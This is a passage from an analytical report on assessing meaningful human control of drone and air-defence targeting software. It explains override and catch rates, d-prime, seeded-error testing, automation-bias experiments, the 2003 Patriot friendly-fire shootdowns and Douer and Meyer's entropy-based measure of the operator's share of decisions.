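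This objection is sound when the human chose a specific object and the facts behind the choice can't change much during the flight. The decision window then closes at launch, and the assessor applies the timing test to the planners, who need to have received the reconnaissance early enough to study it and cancel the launch. A planner who gets a list of 40 targets two minutes before take-off has 3 seconds for each, and has no more control than an operator with 3 seconds of video.

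The older the information is at impact, the less likely it is that a decision made before launch still fits the situation at the target. Suppose someone walks past a warehouse about once an hour, at random times. The chance that someone has arrived since the last look is under 1 per cent for a shell that lands 30 seconds later, but about 28 per cent for a drone that flies for 20 minutes. The planners of the drone attack chose the warehouse, but striking it with a person beside it is a separate decision. They can also make that decision in advance, by knowingly accepting the risk. If they never considered it and the operator can't intervene, the drone will strike regardless of who is there.

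The objection is more convincing for interceptors than for the Zaporizhzhia strike. An incoming attack drone carries no crew, and its status is unlikely to change to that of a civilian aircraft in flight. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, if the investigators' account is right, nobody had chosen the specific object before launch, so the objection doesn't apply to that choice.

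## Measuring override rates and what they show

An operator who has time to reject a wrong proposal may still approve it. An assessor can calculate the *override rate*, the number of overrides divided by the number of proposals, for any system that records button presses. To judge whether the operator notices errors, the assessor must also know which proposals were wrong.

### What the log must contain

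For each proposal the software makes, the log should record its content, the operator's response, how long the response took, and whether the proposal was right. It should also keep a copy of the operator's screen, because without it a reviewer can't tell whether the operator overlooked a visible clue or was never shown one.

Operators can also ignore a recommendation, so a record limited to "approved" and "rejected" is incomplete. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment in which 32 people guided simulated aircraft past enemy fire and could accept, reject or ignore each of the software's recommendations. Ignoring matters most when the operator has only a veto, because silence then counts as approval. The record is the same whether the operator studied the proposal and let it stand or was watching another drone.

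Response time helps separate these cases. A near-instant approval means the operator skipped the judging stage, but a slow approval is weaker evidence that the operator completed it, since they may have been busy elsewhere.

The hardest entry to fill in is what the object actually was. Wreckage or later footage may reveal what the drone hit in an approved strike, but if the operator rejects the strike, the drone flies on and often nobody finds out. The official record can also be biased. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, give the example of assuming that people killed in a strike were combatants unless someone proves otherwise. Under that rule, hardly any approved strike would count as an error. It is better to have reviewers judge a sample of approved and rejected proposals from the best evidence available, without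 telling them what the software proposed or what the operator decided. They should enter "unknown" where the evidence doesn't settle it.

### Two operators with the same override rate

Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong. Two operators each work through all of them, and each overrides 20.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong proposals overridden | 20 of 50 (40%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
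| Correct proposals overridden | 0 of 950 (0%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |
| Wrong results that remain | 30 | 68 |

All of A's overrides removed errors. B rejected the same percentage of wrong proposals as of correct ones, which is what would happen if B rejected one proposal in 50 at random. The last row adds the wrong proposals the operator approved to the correct ones the operator rejected. B's total is 68, whereas the software with no operator would have left 50 errors.

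A rate close to zero is just as ambiguous. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 proposals, an operator who catches every error has an override rate of 0.1 per cent, and one who approves everything has a rate of 0. A log of 300 proposals would probably contain no overrides from either operator.

The assessor should therefore calculate two rates. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong proposals that the operator overrides, and the *false-override rate* is the share of correct proposals that the operator overrides. The assessor needs both because an operator who rejects every proposal has a perfect catch rate.

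Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, combines the two rates into one measure of ability called *d-prime*. The theory assumes that every proposal gives the operator some impression that something is wrong, and that the operator overrides when this impression is strong enough. Wrong proposals give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. D-prime is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations:

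d-prime = z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into 1, 16 per cent into −1 and 2.3 per cent into −2. In spreadsheets, it is usually named NORM.S.INV.

Operator B's two rates are equal, so B's d-prime is 0, which means B can't tell wrong proposals from correct ones. Operator A's false-override rate is exactly 0, for which *z* has no finite value. A common correction counts half a case instead of none, which makes the rate 0.5/950, or about 0.05 per cent. A's d-prime is then −0.25 − (−3.28), or about 3.0. Because this figure depends on the correction, a report should also state the raw counts.

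D-prime measures an operator's ability to recognise errors separately from their caution. For example, two more operators might see the same 1,000 proposals and both have a d-prime of 2. One overrides only when fairly sure, and catches 50 per cent of the wrong proposals while rejecting 2.3 per cent of the correct ones. The other overrides at the slightest doubt, and catches 84 per cent while rejecting 16 per cent. Their override rates are about 4.7 and 19 per cent, although they are equally good at recognising errors. An organisation's preference between them should depend on how serious each kind of mistake is. Approving a wrong strike may kill someone, while rejecting a good landing site may waste a minute of battery.

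D-prime doesn't measure how much of the outcome depends on the operator, which takes a separate calculation based on entropy.

### Seeded errors and a baseline without the machine

When software is wrong only once in 1,000 proposals, the assessor has very few errors to count. The solution is to add *seeded errors*, wrong proposals that the assessor deliberately places in a trial. The assessor knows in advance that these proposals are wrong and can decide how many to include.

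Airports already run a similar test on security officers. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger) describes software that occasionally adds a prerecorded bomb or other threat to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, partly to monitor how well officers detect it. To test a drone crew, an assessor could replay a recorded flight and move the software's "tank" label onto a tractor, or mark a roof with people on it as a clear landing site. Like the earlier flight tests, these trials need an unarmed drone or a simulator.

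Some seeded errors should be omissions, in which the software fails to mark a real target or hazard. An omission gives the operator no proposal to override, so an operator who relies on the software to find everything can have a good catch rate for wrong proposals and still miss the omissions.

The number of seeded errors a test needs depends on what the assessor has to show. An operator who catches 5 per cent of errors would miss 60 in a row with a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. If an operator catches none of 60 seeded errors, the assessor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true catch rate is below about 5 per cent. When an operator catches none, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of seeded errors, so a test with 20 errors can only show that the rate is below about 15 per cent. Intermediate results are also imprecise. Operator A's 20 catches out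 of 50 are compatible with a true catch rate of about 28 to 54 per cent.

A low catch rate still has two possible explanations. The operator may defer to the software, or the picture may be too poor for anyone to see the error. To tell these apart, the assessor needs a baseline in which operators judge the same pictures without the software's label. Suppose operators recognise the tractor 90 per cent of the time without a label, but accept the label "tank" on half of the same pictures. The label has changed their judgement through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information contradicts it. If they recognise the tractor only half the time without the label, the main problem is picture quality, and the crew needs a better camera.

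The simplest way to get a baseline is to ask for the operator's own answer before showing the software's. But this can change the behaviour being measured. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people deliberate before they see a machine's recommendation might reduce their deference to it. If the software's label appears with the picture in service, a test that asks for the operator's answer first may make the crew look more independent than it is. An alternative is to have half the crew judge one set of pictures with the software and a second set without it, and swap the sets for the other half.

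### Experiments with students, the public and cadets

Holbrook and colleagues ran two simulated drone-strike experiments in which participants answered before a robot gave its opinion. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. The robot then gave its opinion, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

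The robot's opinion was worthless because it disagreed with half of the participants' answers, regardless of whether the answers were right. The participants didn't know this, although the robot had told them that it could make mistakes.

| | 135 students | 423 online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
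| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |

When the robot disagreed, the students also reversed their decision about the missile in 61.9 per cent of cases, and the online adults in 66.7 per cent. The robot's appearance made little difference. The online adults changed their answer 65.1 per cent of the time for a plain machine that displayed text, and 67.9 per cent for a talking humanoid.

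These results also show that a raw override rate can be misleading. If an override means a final answer that differs from the robot's, the students overrode it in about 21 per cent of all trials and the online adults in about 17 per cent. The robot was wrong half the time, and participants' accuracy fell sharply when it disagreed with them. Yet a supervisor in a real control room might take such override rates as a sign of healthy scepticism.

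The experiments probably exaggerate how often a trained crew would defer. Participants had to rely on a fleeting memory of the symbol, while a drone operator can usually keep looking at the target. They rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, and nobody told them how accurate they or the robot had been. Someone that unsure may reasonably follow an adviser that seems competent. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that people defer more to machines than to each other.

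Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After their first answer, participants usually received advice from either a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm", described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. When participants received advice, they changed their answer 23 per cent of the time.

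The estimated probability of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make a crew more deferential than no course would, although the experiment compared people with different levels of knowledge and experience and didn't train anyone.

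Horowitz and Kahn mostly analysed how often people changed their answers, regardless of whether the advice was right. This measures the adviser's influence, but following good advice isn't a bias. The participants were also barely better than chance at the task, so they had little to lose by taking advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, and guessing would give 2.5.

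A later study by the same two researchers and a colleague casts doubt on their argument that members of the public could stand in for military personnel because there was no reason to expect the groups to differ on this task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public.

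The cadets also followed wrong advice from the algorithm less than half as often as the public did, though the rates depend on which trials are counted. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of all the trials counted, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Using only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age, practice score and knowledge of AI, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. An assessor who reads that a crew "followed wrong advice 4 per cent of the time" should check which trials that percentage is based on.

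Cadets responded to evidence about the adviser's quality too. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or machine made little difference. But cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Failures to follow it made up about 45 per cent of trials in both groups. Kahn and colleagues call this a narrow measure, because someone may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the algorithm.

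The study can't establish whether West Point's training explains the difference, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become far more common. The cadets also weren't drone crews, and no one's life depended on their answers.

People's accounts of their own reliance on machines are weaker evidence than their behavior, because an operator can sincerely claim to treat the software as "just one input" and still approve all of its errors. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. These accounts fit the cadets' results better than those of Holbrook and colleagues.

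Studies of students and survey respondents can therefore show that people sometimes abandon a correct judgement because a machine disagrees, even when the machine has told them it is fallible. The percentages don't carry over to trained crews, who might make this error more or less often. Crews recognise vehicles better and may know the software's usual mistakes, but after months of correct proposals they may stop checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more errors of this kind with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also warns that a system's interface can contribute to automation bias even in users as well trained as pilots.

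### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known military case is Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against enemy ballistic missiles. In the other two, the crews killed three airmen by shooting down a British Tornado, which the system had classified as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18, which it had classified as a ballistic missile.

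The crews had the formal power to prevent this. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot's manufacturer has described the system as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override". But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. The general who commissioned Hawley's review spoke of an "absolute trust in automation".

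Two of the 11 engagements (18 per cent) were wrong, but this figure does not measure how often the crews caught errors, because it covers only the engagements that went ahead. To calculate a catch rate, an assessor would also need the number of false targets the crews rejected. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, but the crews may have rejected many false targets or none.

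Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects. Hawley writes that the developers assumed operators could compensate, but that no test checked this assumption. An assessor could have checked it with seeded errors, by showing crews a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile and counting how many refused to fire.

Hawley's team took part in a later trial of Patriot software meant to correct the faults, and found that simulated friendly-fire shootdowns still happened far too often. The testers continued to treat the operators' performance as secondary and thought questionnaires could mostly cover it. Questionnaires are a poor substitute for seeded errors because operators can't report mistakes they didn't notice.

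The F/A-18 case suggests another kind of seeded error, in which two screens show the same wrong proposal. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, one Patriot battery misclassified the aircraft as a missile, and a second battery then did the same. The agreement made operators at both batteries and at the command centre more confident, although both batteries used the same type of system and could make the same error. An assessor should therefore include some trials with this kind of error.

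Automation bias was only part of the cause. The system for identifying friendly aircraft by radio performed very poorly, communication between units was weak, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the shootdowns to how the military buys and develops software. Hawley warns against putting too much blame on the operators, who largely did what the Army had trained them to do. An override test would have shown that the crews weren't catching errors, but explaining why would have required a wider investigation.

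Hawley uses "effective human supervisory control" to mean that soldiers, not the automated system, make the final firing decisions. By that definition, a crew that accepts the system's recommendations uncritically has no effective control, even if it presses every button. In a later paper, quoted in Breaking Defense, he calls an automated system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

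### How an override test can mislead

Operators who know they are taking a test check more carefully than usual. The assessor can reduce this effect by seeding errors in routine simulator sessions over several weeks, and can fairly tell crews that errors will occur without saying when. Response times can show whether the test resembles normal work. If operators take six seconds to approve a typical proposal in the test and two seconds in service, the test's catch rate probably doesn't apply in service.

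Seeding too many errors has a similar effect, because people spot things more easily when they see them often. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), a trade-press report, describes an experiment in which people watching simulated security cameras missed about 45 per cent of threats when only two appeared in two hours. A crew that sees a wrong proposal every minute will stay alert and stop trusting the software, but it may do neither on a real mission.

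Realistic seeding takes time, however. If one proposal in 20 is a seeded error, 60 seeded errors require 1,200 proposals, which take 2 hours and 40 minutes at 8 seconds each. At one in 100, they require 6,000 proposals and more than 13 hours. An assessor can save time by giving ten operators six errors each, but the result is then a crew average, and one operator who approves everything could go unnoticed.

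The errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some of the threats added to airport X-ray images look artificial, which could undermine the test. A drone operator might learn that a label with slightly blurred edges is always a seeded one, and catch all of them without looking at the vehicle. The best source of seeded errors is the software's own past mistakes. The assessor can also check the errors by asking people outside the crew to pick out the seeded proposals from the labels alone. If they succeed more often than chance, the errors need to be more realistic.

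An error can also be too well hidden for an operator to catch. In the harder rounds of the aircraft test, one of the identifying features was completely covered, so participants couldn't verify the advice. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out when they measured automation bias. In a drone test, the baseline without the machine serves the same purpose by showing which errors an operator could have seen.

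The last danger is that managers treat the override rate as a target. Suppose Operator A's employer decides that 2 per cent is suspiciously low and demands 5 per cent, or 50 overrides in 1,000 proposals. A has already rejected the 20 proposals that looked wrong. The 980 that A approved include 30 errors, and A meets the target by rejecting 30 of the 980 at random. On average, this catches about one more error and rejects 29 correct proposals. The number of wrong results rises from 30 to 58, which is more than the 50 the software would produce by itself.

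Operators can also cause deaths by overriding a system that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. An employer who wants a target should therefore set both a minimum catch rate for seeded errors and a maximum false-override rate.

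## Calculating the operator's share of the decision from logs

Douer and Meyer designed their responsibility quantification model (ResQu) to measure how much a system's results depend on the operator, which catch rates don't show. The model produces a number from 0 to 1, the fraction of the variation in outcomes that the machine's output does not account for. They call this number comparative human causal responsibility, and in this report it is the *operator's share*.

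Suppose an analyst knows only how the software classified each object and has to guess what the operator did. The operator's share is 0 if the analyst can always guess correctly, and 1 if knowing the classification doesn't help at all.

### Entropy and conditional entropy

The model measures how hard the guess is with *entropy*, a quantity from information theory. For an operator who either engages or aborts, and who engages with probability *p*, the entropy of the action X is

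H(X) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

An operator who engages half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options. One who engages 90 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and one who always engages has an entropy of 0. With more than two options, each option adds a term −*p* log₂ *p*.

*Conditional entropy*, written H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the analyst knows the machine's classification, Y. To calculate it, the analyst sorts the cases by classification, works out the entropy of the operator's actions within each group, and averages the results, weighted by the size of the groups. The operator's share is the remaining uncertainty divided by the original uncertainty:

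share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

H(X,Y) is the entropy of the combinations of action and classification.

### A worked example

Suppose a drone's software has classified 1,000 objects, and the operator has decided what to do about each:

| Machine's classification | Operator engages | Operator aborts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Not a target | 30 | 570 | 600 |
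| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

The operator engages 41 per cent of the objects, so H(X) is 0.977. Within each group, the operator departs from the classification 5 per cent of the time (20 of 400 and 30 of 600). A 5 to 95 split has an entropy of 0.286, so the average across the two groups, H(X|Y), is also 0.286. The operator's share of the decision is 0.286 / 0.977, or about 29 per cent.

The other form of the formula gives the same answer. The four combinations have probabilities of 0.38, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.57, so H(X,Y) is 1.257. Subtracting H(Y), which is 0.971, leaves 0.286.

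If the operator instead engages all 400 marked objects and none of the others, the classification predicts every action, so H(X|Y) and the operator's share are both 0.

The operator's share is 29 per cent, although only 50 of the 1,000 results differ from the machine's classification. The share is not the percentage of cases the operator decided. It rises faster than the override rate because even occasional overrides make the operator much harder to predict. With the same 400 and 600 classifications, overriding 1 per cent of each group would give a share of 8 per cent, and overriding 20 per cent would give 73 per cent.

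The formula is best copied from the 2020 version of the model paper. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) misprints the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X). The mistake is easy to miss because both versions give 29 per cent in the worked example. But if the machine classifies 10 per cent of objects as targets and the operator decides by tossing a coin, the misprinted formula gives the operator's share as 47 per cent instead of 100.

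### How an incomplete log distorts the share

Many logs contain only the software's proposals, which makes the calculation meaningless. Suppose the log above listed only the 400 objects classified as targets. The classification would then be the same in every case and couldn't help predict the operator's actions, so the share would be 100 per cent, even if the operator had approved 399 of the 400. If the operator had approved all 400, the formula would divide zero by zero. The log therefore has to include objects that the software examined but did not classify as targets.

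The assessor must also decide which unmarked objects count. If the log included another 9,000 bushes and sheds that the software left unmarked and the operator ignored, the share in the example would fall from 29 to about 17 per cent, even though nobody acted differently. A sensible rule is to count only objects that the operator could plausibly have engaged, and to do so for every crew being compared.

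The full version of Douer and Meyer's formula includes everything the machine measured and calculated, as well as its final classification. Suppose the screen also shows the machine's confidence that an object is a target, and the operator rejects every "target" scored below 60 per cent and engages every "not a target" scored above 45 per cent. If this rule explains all 50 overrides, the operator's share falls from 29 per cent to 0, because the machine's output predicts every action. An assessor whose log leaves out the scores would mistake this rule for independent judgement.

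The formula should use what the drone did as well as which button the operator pressed. In the full model, the outcome is Z, the action the system carries out. An operator who presses "abort" too late has tried to override the machine but hasn't changed the result.

Using outcomes introduces a different error, however. The model assumes that no noise inside the system blocks information, so it attributes all unexplained variation to the human. Suppose an operator approves everything, but jamming randomly blocks 5 per cent of the attack commands. The outcomes differ from the classifications in 20 of 400 cases, and the operator's calculated share is 12 per cent even though the operator contributed nothing. The assessor should calculate the share from both the commands and the outcomes, and investigate any difference between the two results.

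Finally, the log must contain enough cases. In the worked example, 1,000 cases are compatible with a true share of roughly 24 to 36 per cent. With 100 cases in the same proportions, the range widens to roughly 15 to 52 per cent.

### What share a rational operator would have

Researchers can also use the model to predict the operator's share before a system enters service. Douer and Meyer did this for a simplified weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final choice to a human. They assumed that the operator knows how accurate the machine is, has independent information about the object, and combines that information optimally with the machine's classification.

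If the operator and the machine place the same value on each kind of success and mistake, the operator's share of the decision depends mainly on their relative ability to tell targets from non-targets, measured by d-prime. The share falls below 20 per cent when the machine's d-prime is more than twice the operator's, and is close to zero when it is three times as high. It is close to 100 per cent when the operator's d-prime is three times the machine's. When the two are equal, the share is about 40 to 60 per cent if both are good and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, because the operator has little reason to change a decision on the advice of a poor machine.

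Replacing accurate software with worse software would raise the operator's share of the decision, and probably the number of mistakes too, so a high share does not necessarily mean the system is good.

### Two experiments with students

Douer and Meyer tested these predictions on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors in a factory. In each trial, a rectangle representing an item appeared on a screen for up to 30 seconds, and the student judged whether the item was intact or defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of intact items, so nobody could always be right. A red or green square showed the machine's classification. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

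The experimenters controlled the students' accuracy by changing how much the groups overlapped. Half the students had a d-prime of 1 and half had 2.3. Every student worked with two machines, one at each of these levels, and completed 100 trials with each machine, the first 50 mainly for learning. The less accurate machine classified 69 per cent of items correctly and the more accurate one 87 per cent.

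| Students | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the order of the four results correctly but badly underestimated the less accurate students' share of the decision when they worked with the accurate machine. Those students overestimated their own ability and gave the machine's classification too little weight. They reached a d-prime of 2.0 with the machine, while the machine alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better to copy it every time. The part of their share that exceeded the model's prediction came mostly from harmful overrides.

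In a second experiment, 30 students with a d-prime of 1 worked with two machines that both had a d-prime of 2.3. One used the threshold that suited the students' scoring. The other was far more cautious and showed red for 99.6 per cent of defective items, but also for 65 per cent of intact ones, so only about half of the items it marked red were defective. The model predicted that students would rely much less on the cautious machine, giving them a 73 per cent share of the decision with it and 12 per cent with the matching machine. Their measured shares were 85 and 43 per cent, respectively.

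The cautious machine is like recognition software that marks every large vehicle as a possible tank to avoid missing one. Its operator has a larger share of the decision because they have to sort the tanks from the lorries. A manufacturer could therefore raise the operator's share just by lowering the software's threshold for marking a vehicle, but the extra false alarms would take up the operator's time.

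Across the six conditions of the two experiments, predicted and measured shares rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98, but they were not always close. In both cases where a less accurate student worked with an accurate machine that had a matching threshold, the measured share exceeded the prediction by more than 30 percentage points. An assessor who wants to know what a crew actually does should therefore measure its share instead of relying on the prediction.

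The students' ratings of their own contribution followed the measured shares, with a correlation of 0.94 between the averages for the six conditions. But the students were told after every trial whether they had been right, and drone crews often aren't. Their ratings also depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on what they had actually contributed.

### A control room in a cheese factory

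*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli dairy. When a sensor signals that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports that a full container is empty.

Alerts are correct 99.975 per cent of the time. Operators estimated that they could correctly judge whether a container was full or empty 90 per cent of the time by remembering when they had last filled it. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average, and checking an empty one costs 750. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, there is a 99.775 per cent chance that the container is empty. Checking would then cost 748 shekels on average, compared with about 11 for flushing without a check. The best policy is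 therefore to follow every alert, which makes the operator's share of the decision 0.

The researchers then asked five employees about a case in which an operator followed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five rated the responsibility of the operator in the case as low. The shift supervisor rated it as full, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave ratings similar to the supervisor's. Five people are too few to support general conclusions, and the zero describes an ideal operator, not logged behaviour. Still, the case suggests that an assessor shouldn't estimate an operator's share by asking the operator's managers.

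### Operators who expose the measure's weaknesses

The following operators all work with the machine from the worked example, which classifies 400 objects as targets and 600 as non-targets:

| Operator | Engages, of 400 "targets" | Engages, of 600 "non-targets" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the machine | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| Does the opposite | 0 | 600 | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 200 | 300 | 100% |
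| Always aborts | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The score for an operator who decides by tossing a coin correctly identifies the operator as the effective decision-maker, because the machine's output has no effect on the outcome, even though the operator decides badly. The share measures the operator's influence, not the quality of their judgement, so an assessor has to report it with the catch rate and the false-override rate.

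A more serious flaw is that the operator who does the opposite scores 0 despite reversing all 1,000 results, because the machine's classification predicts every action perfectly. The operator who always aborts also determines every result but has no score. Such operators are unlikely in practice and easy to spot in the table of actions, so the assessor should always check that table before calculating the share.

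A more realistic problem is an operator who judges every object independently but usually agrees with the machine, which lowers the operator's calculated share of the decision. Suppose 40 per cent of objects are real targets, and operator and machine are each right 98 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors. The operator's calculated share is then only about 24 per cent, even though the operator never looks at the machine's output.

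The operator's low score of 24 per cent is defensible as a measure of *unique* contribution, because letting the machine act alone would change only about 39 of 1,000 results. Swapping X and Y in the formula gives the machine a share of 24 per cent as well. The rest is overlap that either could have produced alone, so it would be wrong to attribute the other 76 per cent to the machine.

The log can't show whether an operator agrees with the machine out of deference or after an independent check. An assessor can test this by seeding errors in the machine's labels in a simulator, because an operator who judges independently will still be correct about 98 per cent of the time.

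### Changing conditions and missing time

The model assumes *stationarity*, meaning that the probabilities stay the same throughout the log. In practice they can change as a drone crew learns or tires, or when the software is updated. Suppose the operator in the worked example made all 50 overrides in the first 500 cases and none in the last 500, and the machine's classifications were split 200 to 300 in each half. The operator's share would then be 48 per cent in the first half and 0 in the second. The overall figure of 29 per cent describes neither half and does not show that the operator stopped contributing.

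Douer and Meyer reply that an analyst can calculate the share repeatedly to see whether it stabilizes. They also recommend testing how much the result changes under different assumptions, and note that a rough estimate of the ratio between human and machine ability is often enough. In later work, they suggest limiting the calculation to stable periods. This restriction works well for learning, which levels off, but less well for fatigue, which returns on every shift. An assessor should calculate the share separately for early and late hours and compare the results, though each calculation will then use fewer cases.

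The model also omits time, so it can predict the same share for an operator who must approve each strike as for one who can only veto it, because both receive the same information. The difference matters when the operator has only two seconds to respond, because under a veto the strike goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model omits how quickly people can process information, and they propose adding it. Until someone does, an assessor who uses the model to predict an operator's share should measure the operator's accuracy in the time actually available for the decision. Shares calculated from logged outcomes reflect late responses, but they don't show whether the operator was too slow or accepted the machine's proposal.

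### Measures for a single past event

Investigators often have to explain a single strike, but they can't use entropy for this because a single event has no distribution. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) keeps the original formula for repeated past decisions and adds two measures for a single decision.

The first is the operator's share of the information behind the decision. The investigator estimates the probability that the object was a target three times: from the machine's output alone, from what the operator saw alone, and from both combined. The share depends on how far the combined estimate is from each of the others:

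information share = D(combined, machine) / (D(combined, machine) + D(combined, operator))

D is the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

In Douer and Meyer's example, adapted here to a strike decision, one object in five is a target. The software classifies an object as a target, but the operator sees strong evidence against this and rejects the classification. The object was a target. The probability of a target was 72 per cent from the software alone, 1 per cent from the operator's evidence alone and 8 per cent from both. The distances are about 0.58 for the software and 0.16 for the operator. The operator's information share, calculated from the unrounded distances, is 79 per cent.

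The other measure is *reasonability*, which rates the action by what the operator could have known at the time. If a correct decision earns 10 points, a wrong engagement loses 10 and a missed target loses 20, then with an 8 per cent chance of a target the expected value is −8.4 for engaging and 7.6 for rejecting. The measure divides *e* raised to the expected value of the chosen action by *e* raised to the expected value of the best one. Rejecting scores 1 and engaging scores almost 0, so the operator acted reasonably by rejecting, although the decision turned out to be wrong.

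Measuring information share separately from reasonability is useful because the two can differ. An operator who sees only a blur labeled "tank" has no independent evidence, so the combined estimate equals the machine's and the information share is 0. Approving the strike may still score 1 for reasonability, in which case investigators should look at whoever supplied the poor picture.

However, the reasonability score depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If the investigator divided all the points by 100, the preferences would be the same, but in the example, engaging would score 0.85 instead of almost 0. A report should therefore state the values and show how the score changes with their scale. The information share has two other weaknesses. Someone has to convert what the operator saw into a probability, and the measure assumes that the operator combined the evidence perfectly. Because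 of that assumption, it describes what a rational person would have done with the evidence, not what the operator actually thought.

### Counterfactual and causal alternatives

Other researchers start by asking a *counterfactual* question about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Suppose software labels a tractor as a tank, and an operator who approves everything approves this strike too. The operator's entropy share is 0, but the strike needed the operator's consent, so a refusal would have prevented it.

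An older measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern gives this operator a responsibility of 1. Their formula is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the person's action would make a difference, and here N is 0. If the strike had needed two approvals out of three and all three reviewers had approved, each would have a responsibility of 1/2, because one of the others would have had to refuse before that reviewer's vote mattered. Douer and Meyer object that the measure is deterministic and covers only a known set of actions, whereas a designer needs an average over uncertain future events.

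*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter test, under which a person is responsible only if they had a strategy guaranteed to prevent the outcome whatever the others did. An operator whose consent is necessary meets this test, because refusing always prevents the strike, but an operator whose veto the software ignores one time in 100 does not. The test is clear, but it can't measure degrees of control.

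*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) allows for such probabilities. In its example, two self-driving vehicles approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Braking would have failed to stop vehicle A 20 per cent of the time and vehicle B 60 per cent of the time. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 12 per cent.

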